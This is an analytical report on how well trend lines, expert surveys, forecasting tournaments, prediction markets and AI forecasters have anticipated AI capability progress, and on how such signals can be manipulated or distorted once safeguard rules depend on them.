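Using data from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. In a February 2026 reanalysis that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argued that METR's data cannot distinguish between trajectories.

All three curves in the table pass through five hours in November 2025 and have a doubling time of about 4.3 months at that point.

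| Shape of growth | December 2026 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve that levels off at 100 hours | 30 hours | 78 hours |
| Exponential | 41 hours | 330 hours |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | 46 hours | 650 hours |

Before November 2025, the first two curves differ by at most about 5%, far less than the uncertainty in any horizon. The third also passes close to GPT-2's two seconds in 2019. After 13 months the three still roughly agree, but after 26 months the highest forecast is eight times the lowest. METR does not fit S-curves because, before growth slows, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

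Choosing between the curves therefore requires an argument about causes. One argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, could expand very quickly only while it used a small share of developers' compute. If it starts at 1% of the total and grows 25-fold a year while total compute grows fivefold, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. In the third year it would need more compute than the developer has, and from then on it can grow no faster than the total.

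People who made this argument early in 2026 expected growth to slow that year or in 2027. The November estimate showed no slowdown, which counts against 2026 but doesn't rule out 2027. The argument also holds only if developers don't find more efficient training methods, perhaps with the help of AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence for the steepest of the three curves.

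### The combined capabilities index

A scale that combines many benchmarks, like the one in Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" paper, can track progress for longer than a single suite of tasks. When models approach the maximum score on an easy benchmark, a harder one can replace it, provided some models have been tested on both. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this approach to compare models over time.

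The same progress can appear as linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the time horizon if each extra point on the index multiplies the horizon by a fixed amount. Suppose the index rises 12 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then corresponds to four points, so a new model that scores eight points higher should have four times the horizon. If the index starts rising twice as fast, the doubling time halves to two months.

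A forecaster can use this relationship to estimate horizons too long for METR's tasks to measure, but it may not hold outside the range where both measures have data. The index also has no natural unit, so a regulator would find it harder to justify a threshold of 170 points than one of a week's work. Ho and colleagues' forecast from their index was slightly too low, and METR's trend from the same years needed a similar upward correction.

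Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence because they test related skills. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, a machine learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A combined index made up largely of code and mathematics could accelerate even if progress in other abilities does not.

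### Test tasks and everyday work

The largest reported gap between the trend and practical work comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures with horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the leading model on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

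Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of experienced staff, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Impossible tasks would also lower the companies' figures. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

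Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This is harder to explain by the difference between newcomers and experienced staff, because a constant difference would not affect the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, had found that AI did worse on the messier of their own tasks, which lacked clear feedback or involved changing conditions, but improved on them about as fast as on the others. Four months at one company is too short a record to overturn the longer trend, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves. Naam's finding is still the most direct evidence so far that the doubling time on test tasks may not hold for real work.

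### A trigger based on the rate, the level or neither

An error in a model's measured time horizon shifts the forecast by the same amount for every threshold. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, the model is 1.2 doublings further along than the developer thinks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast date for any threshold will be about four months too late. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant thresholds. For a threshold three doublings away, the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months per doubling shifts the date by two months. For one eight doublings away, the difference between 3.6 and seven months shifts it by more than two years.

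The rate is therefore most useful for deciding when to start preparing, as long as the developer recalculates it with every new model. The rate alone cannot trigger most safeguards, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months might be going from one minute to two or from one week to two. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an exception because the danger there is the speed itself. But confirming a change in speed takes several models. Kwa and colleagues suspected in 2025 that growth had accelerated in 2024, and METR's stronger evidence came only in January 2026.

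A developer using a rule based on the level would have to choose which estimate counts. In February 2026, a 40-hour rule would have triggered for Opus 4.6 if it used the top of the 95% interval (66 hours), but not if it used the central estimate (12 hours). Using the top of the interval gives an earlier warning. But that figure partly reflects a shortage of hard tasks, so a developer could reach the threshold without any improvement in its models.

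Neither number measures whether an AI can help someone build a weapon, which may depend on laboratory knowledge that METR's tasks do not test. The trend is better suited to scheduling direct tests for such dangers. A developer that tested at every expected doubling of the horizon would have tested every seven months under the 2025 estimate and would now test every 3.6 months.

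## How well surveys, tournaments and markets have foreseen AI progress

Crowds have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, badly when forecasting several years ahead and less badly when forecasting one year ahead. But they have overestimated some practical effects, including how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory. In the best-documented tournament, researchers found no evidence that pooled forecasts were more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend.

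### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, from pandemics to AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

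| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

For the three benchmarks, each figure appears to be the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many such questions, because results should land in the upper half of the forecast as often as the lower half. But these four results all come from one technology, so they are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

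The same people made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Wind experts, by contrast, had overestimated future costs.

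Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a developer could not use these scores to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

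The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says both formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI test scores moved quickly, so the overall result is little guide to how a trend line would have done on the four AI questions. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a panel of forecasters instead of a trend line.

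### A survey one year ahead

Forecasts for a single year have been better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year, in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
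| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The crowd was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where the crowd was 7 points too high and a forecast of no change would have been 9 points too low. The crowd's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch AI also described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but that was when the result stood at 66.3%, and a later correction doubled the error to almost 13 points.

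The crowd's one large miss was on Cybench, where it expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons. Some noted that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what their models could do, but a developer that needs a warning has to know only about the models' abilities.

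AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were more optimistic about AI than almost any other group, which may explain why they did better than the 2022 tournament participants. But they also had a shorter period to forecast and more recent test results to extrapolate. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

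Even this group underestimated the AI industry's revenue. The median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

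### Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings

The questions closest to a safeguard trigger asked whether OpenAI would raise three of the risk ratings it gave its own models, and all three rose. The median respondent had given a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high.

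The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company are too few to show much about the crowd's accuracy. But the crowd gave the lowest probability to the change with the most serious consequences, the only one of the three that raised a rating to "high".

Forecasters who thought OpenAI's weapons rating would stay at Medium mostly doubted that a model could give real help to people without expertise. Epoch AI considers them mistaken, because GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, seems able to give such help. But OpenAI gave its first High rating in July of that year as a precaution, so a forecaster could have judged the July model correctly and still got the rating wrong by failing to predict how cautious OpenAI would be.

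A fourth question, on whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, could not be resolved because the company removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The median respondent had given a 40% chance of a rise. Any forecast tied to a developer's own categories carries this risk, since the developer can change them before the question closes.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

The least accurate forecast of when AI would gain a dangerous ability comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most expected it to take until after 2030 for AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Working with SecureBio, a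 biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. A government that had scheduled safeguards for the date these experts expected AI to reach that level would have been about five years late by the experts' own reckoning.

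People made the opposite mistake about hands-on work in a later survey. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025. The table shows the median forecasts of how many would complete all three core tasks.

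| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All three groups of forecasters expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference. Only four or five people in each trial group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it would very likely have detected success rates like those the virologists predicted.

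The virologists were the furthest off, despite their deep knowledge of laboratory work. The trial does not establish that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk. They had also predicted less change than the experts in the 2022 tournament, on both AI and climate technology, and a group that usually expects less to happen will look skilful whenever less happens. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that this was a single trial.

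Across the two studies, people underestimated how well AI would answer questions about experiments but overestimated how much it would help someone carry them out. A developer that used the virology test as its trigger would have acted in 2025, while one that waited for a trial like Active Site's would not yet have had a reason to act.

### Asking what a test result would mean

Crowds can also forecast what would happen if AI passed a particular test, which helps in choosing a threshold in advance. In the biorisk study, experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safety measures and that the law required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

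Two surveys suggest that a regulator should not assume people will raise their estimates as far as a conditional forecast implies once the condition is met. In the biorisk study, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, yet forecasters in the later survey still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, before they knew the results of the laboratory trial. The surveys used different people and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

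When the forecasters learned that AI had not helped the novices, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Estimates also converged after the forecasters saw the result and each other's answers, perhaps because the evidence settled some disagreements or because people moved towards the group.

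METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried the same approach on automated AI research, in a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Results above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly have changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

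This is a good use of a crowd because it identifies which test is worth building. The forecast has not yet resolved. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is less than threefold and uses a different baseline. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. The panel makes both short-term and long-term forecasts, so some of them can already be checked.

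In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the set contained only 15 problems. The previous leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but the test was so small that solving four more problems made the error look very large.

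The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is more informative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

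The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation of METR's older trend. At the seven-month doubling time METR published in 2025, 1.5 hours grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the 4.3-month doubling time METR had published in January 2026, it grows to 5.8 hours. The panelists may not have used the older trend, but extending the newer one would have given a more accurate forecast.

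The final result may be higher still. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is METR's usual 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was for earlier models, it is now around eight hours, more than twice the panel's forecast. This estimate is rough because METR had not published 80% horizons for the newest models as of October (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). If it is right, AI reached an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2026, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037.

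### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, only one of which had been solved before 2026. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

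AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. In September 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* reported that within 88 hours about 10,000 OpenAI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians then verified all 17 million lines of the proof with several proof-checking programs.

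The forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 were far too low as predictions of what AI could do. The first will probably still earn an excellent score, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which cannot happen until at least two years after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", giving the 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been about the proof itself, the same forecast would have scored 0.81.

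In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he put the chance by 2027 at only 2% because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Many panelists with high forecasts cited the same statement. Some with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

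The panel's median therefore combines opinions about mathematics and prize rules. A safeguard rule based on the official answer would trigger in late 2028 at the earliest. When someone solved one of these problems before, the Clay Institute took more than seven years to confirm the award.

Other crowds answered slightly different questions:

- In July 2025, a thinly traded play-money market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029.
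- On Metaculus, 230 people had answered isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by November 2025, with a pooled chance of 38%.
- In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

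In all of these forecasts, a solution this soon was possible but less likely than not. A developer that wanted to prepare for an event with a 30% chance would have had some warning from the play-money market and the larger Metaculus crowd.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself gave much less warning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecast a resolution in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the proof. Between those two forecasts, OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, and on 6 October the company announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the proof still came as a huge surprise.

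Mowshowitz adds that treating the 2035 figure as a current forecast is slightly unfair, because many people enter a prediction and don't revise it. Active forecasters probably expected an earlier date, though nothing close to 2026. But anyone relying on the site to trigger a safeguard would still have seen the outdated number. A trend formula avoids this problem if someone reruns it when new data arrive.

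### Markets in AI contracts

Traders with money at stake have a reason to keep their forecasts current, and real-money prices moved quickly after the Riemann proof. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the market probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the new price is an overreaction and the old one was too low. He also thinks the prices for several later dates are too low to make sense.

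A rule with a cutoff anywhere between 5% and 50% would have triggered that week, but only in response to a proof that was already in the news. The market therefore gave no advance warning of the proof. Any warning it gave was about the next breakthrough, and its price may have been far off.

Trading in AI contracts can be small even when public interest in the subject is great. By November 2026, traders had traded $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, not much more than they had staked on Kalshi's 24 House districts in 2024. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's total volume for the third quarter at about $142 billion.

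With so little trading, a market price indicates only a range of probabilities. Polymarket displayed an 18% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.75 and $2 trillion. A trader had to pay 21 cents to bet on that outcome and 85 cents to bet against it. Anyone who thought the true chance was between 15% and 21% had no reason to trade, so the price could not show which probability in that range was right. For the next valuation range up, the gap ran from about 3% to 11%. A small buyer could move such a price across a cutoff without having any new information.

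The valuation contract also concerns a company's finances, which outsiders can study from its filings. A contract on whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon would depend on facts that few people outside the developer know, and insiders who traded could be accused of insider trading. No one seems to have published accuracy scores for markets on AI capabilities, so it is unknown how they compare with surveys or trends. The case for using them rests on their record in elections and other fields where trading is heavier.

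### AI systems as forecasters

AI could remove some of the practical limits of crowd forecasting, because a program can answer thousands of questions and update every forecast daily. On general questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, where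 human judgement should have the greatest advantage.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, had already objected to the institute's account of an earlier survey on when AI would outperform them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI.

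Metaculus made a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or "bots", answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each yes-or-no question that ended in "yes" was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score favours the professionals. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They gave the eventual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier they had scored −20, or about 18% less.

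The professionals had a clearer lead as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Both projects found the best humans and the best AI systems nearly level, so their results differ less than their headlines suggest. The Metaculus tournament ended in April, before the newest models came out.

Metaculus found that combining forecasting bots improved accuracy at first, but that teams larger than about ten did worse. One likely reason is that the bots share underlying models, so adding more of them brings in little independent opinion. Nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

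Skill at forecasting general questions may also not carry over to AI thresholds. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament ended in "no", and Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots were to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice works for most news events but not for a field in which the status quo is rapid growth. In 2022, superforecasters with excellent records on geopolitics expected too little change in AI.

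Claude's own forecast of the Riemann proof was far too low. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the slow Metaculus forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a solution by 2035, implied a chance of nearly 1% in any 40 days if a solution was equally likely at any time. Claude later said its largest error was failing to consider why someone would ask, since the question was itself evidence that a proof might already exist.

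## What happens to a signal once a rule depends on it

Nearly all the track records so far come from forecasts that no rule depended on. No law took effect because Polymarket's price for a Trump victory passed 60%, and no developer had to delay a model because METR's trend line reached 40 hours. When a forecast can trigger an expensive response, people have a reason to influence it, and the response can change the outcome being forecast. A signal with a good record may therefore become less reliable once a rule uses it. Austin's alert system did depend on its signal, but that signal was a count of new hospital patients, which residents and businesses could hardly falsify.

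### When the response changes the price

A forecast that leads to a successful response can look like a mistake. If a disease model predicts 14,400 infections, the city closes its restaurants in response, and only 6,400 people are infected, the model scores poorly even though its warning was useful. Modellers can avoid this by forecasting what will happen if nobody acts, but that doesn't work for traders in a prediction market, who are paid according to what actually happens.

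*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for company boards and bank supervisors who learn from market prices. Suppose a board wants to replace the chief executive if the company would otherwise be worth less than $50 million, and a replacement would add $20 million. A company worth $45 million under its current chief executive will trade at $65 million, because investors expect the board to act. A company worth $65 million without any change trades at the same price, so the board cannot tell from the price alone whether to replace the chief executive.

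The board can tell the two cases apart if its own estimate is never wrong by more than $10 million, half of what a replacement adds. With worse information, the model has no consistent set of prices, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown in trading, even though traders in the model know exactly how healthy the company is. A market price is therefore a poor substitute for a decision-maker's own investigation.

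The same problem could affect AI safeguards. For example, a contract might pay $1 if someone uses a particular model in a major cyberattack this year. If traders know that the chance is 40% without stronger safeguards and 5% with them, and a rule requires the safeguards when the price goes above $0.20, no price is correct. Above $0.20, the safeguards apply, so the contract is worth $0.05 and traders sell. At $0.20 or less, the safeguards don't apply, so the contract is worth $0.40 and traders buy. If officials use discretion instead and traders trust them to act, the price can settle at $0.05, the same as for a harmless model.

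Traders also have less reason to reveal bad news. Someone who discovers that the AI model is dangerous and buys at $0.15 will lose $0.10 per contract on average if the purchase alerts officials and they act. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) find in a theoretical model that informed investors become reluctant to make large trades in this situation.

Some evidence of the effect comes from banking. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after supervisors gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings. Investors presumably expected the supervisors to step in.

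Circularity is a much smaller problem for a contract on what an AI model can do. Safeguards on a finished model make an attack less likely, but they don't change the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A market on that score would be circular only if a high price also led the developer to stop or alter training.

### Contracts that allow for the response

Bond and colleagues' main remedy is a second contract that pays $1 if the board intervenes. A company value of $65 million then indicates a bad chief executive if the second contract trades near $1, and a good one if it trades near zero. In theory this works however poor the board's own information is, but outsiders must be able to verify the intervention. An exchange could settle a contract on whether Anthropic announces a higher tier of safeguards, but would struggle with one on whether a company has quietly tightened its internal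 security.

Committing in advance to follow the price does not solve the problem. Bond and colleagues show that the board would then make the wrong decision over a range of company values at least as wide as the gain from intervening, which is $20 million in the example. Bond and Goldstein conclude in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015) that a government sometimes does best to promise to rely less on prices.

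Another remedy is a contract conditional on no action. If officials introduce safeguards, the exchange refunds everyone. If they don't, each contract pays $1 if an attack occurs and nothing otherwise. The fair price in the cyberattack example is then $0.40, whatever traders expect officials to do.

A strict rule removes the penalty for false warnings, because the exchange would refund every contract when the price passed $0.20. A rival who wanted to delay a harmless model could buy at $0.60 and get the whole stake back, and honest traders would gain nothing by correcting the price. Officials could restore the penalty by ignoring the price in, say, one case out of ten. If the true chance of an attack was 5%, the rival would then lose an average of $0.055 per contract, a tenth of the difference between $0.60 and $0.05. But officials would also leave one dangerous model in ten without safeguards,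 which few governments would accept. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, a laboratory study, suggests that manipulation may be less of a problem in practice. If so, always following the price gives better decisions.

Conditional prices can also mislead when officials have their own test results. If officials act on most of the models they find dangerous, the models they leave alone will mostly be harmless. Traders will expect this, so the market price for harm conditional on no action will be low. That price is a poor guide to what would happen if officials left a dangerous model alone.

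### Moving a price on purpose

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006 by giving some traders a bonus that depended on the contract's median price. These traders bid higher, but the others offset their bids and the market stayed as accurate as before. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which manipulation can improve accuracy, because a manipulator's bad prices make it more profitable for other people to become informed and trade against the manipulator.

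Manipulation did more damage in other laboratory markets. In one experiment, well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers made the price useless as a forecast, although the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. In another, closing prices pointed to the right answer in more than 90% of markets without manipulators but in only 68% to 75% of markets with them. Suspecting manipulation was also enough to make people trust accurate prices less.

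The best evidence from live markets comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups on Manifold, a site where people traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in the first group and lowered it by five in the second, and they placed no bets in the third.

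Prices moved back towards their old levels fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. One likely reason is that people treat a price as evidence. In the researchers' simulations, the more traders adjusted their beliefs to match the price, the less the price recovered. When they relied on it completely, it did not recover at all.

The markets had an average of 27 traders each at the time of the bet, and many concerned AI. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus were harder to manipulate. The study excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so its results apply mainly to thin markets. But a market on a dangerous AI capability could well be thin. A follow-up using a currency exchangeable for dollars also gave broadly similar results. A five-point change would matter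 to a rule if the price was already near the cutoff.

The pricing formula in Rasooly and Rozzi's paper gives an estimate of the cost of manipulation. An automated market maker holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, sets the price at n/(n + y) and keeps the product of y and n constant. With 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs 105.5 units and buys 201 "yes" shares. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only 5 units.

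The expected loss is proportional to the size of the reserves. For the same move to cost $1 million on average, the market maker would need about 200 million shares of each kind. A leading developer could easily lose more than $1 million from a delayed release. Other traders would raise the cost by pushing the price back, but only if enough of them knew the price was wrong.

### Trading by insiders

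Insiders move prices by trading on what they know. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the exchange was examining a handful of small bets on Katie Zacharia, who got the job. In August, Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026) had reported that Kalshi was trying to show it was policing insider trading. An exchange can see which accounts made a suspicious bet, but it also has to find out what their owners knew.

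Barring insiders from trading AI contracts would make the price fairer but less useful. When a developer's staff trade on unpublished test results, they profit from confidential information, but the price can give an early warning. Without their trades, the price reflects outsiders' guesses. The worst case is an employee who bets on whether a model has crossed a threshold and also helps decide whether it has.

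### Compute just below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to train a little less. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to cut it by about 17% to stay under the EU's main threshold. If loss falls with compute raised to the power of 0.05, as in the earlier example, this cut raises the reducible part of the loss by only about 1%. Developers therefore give up very little performance to avoid the rule unless their planned run is far above the threshold.

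A developer could also train several specialised models, each below the threshold, and use software to send each request to the right one. California's law counts the compute used in later fine-tuning, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. But a regulator still has to decide what counts as a single model, and distillation can pass on abilities from a larger model to a smaller one.

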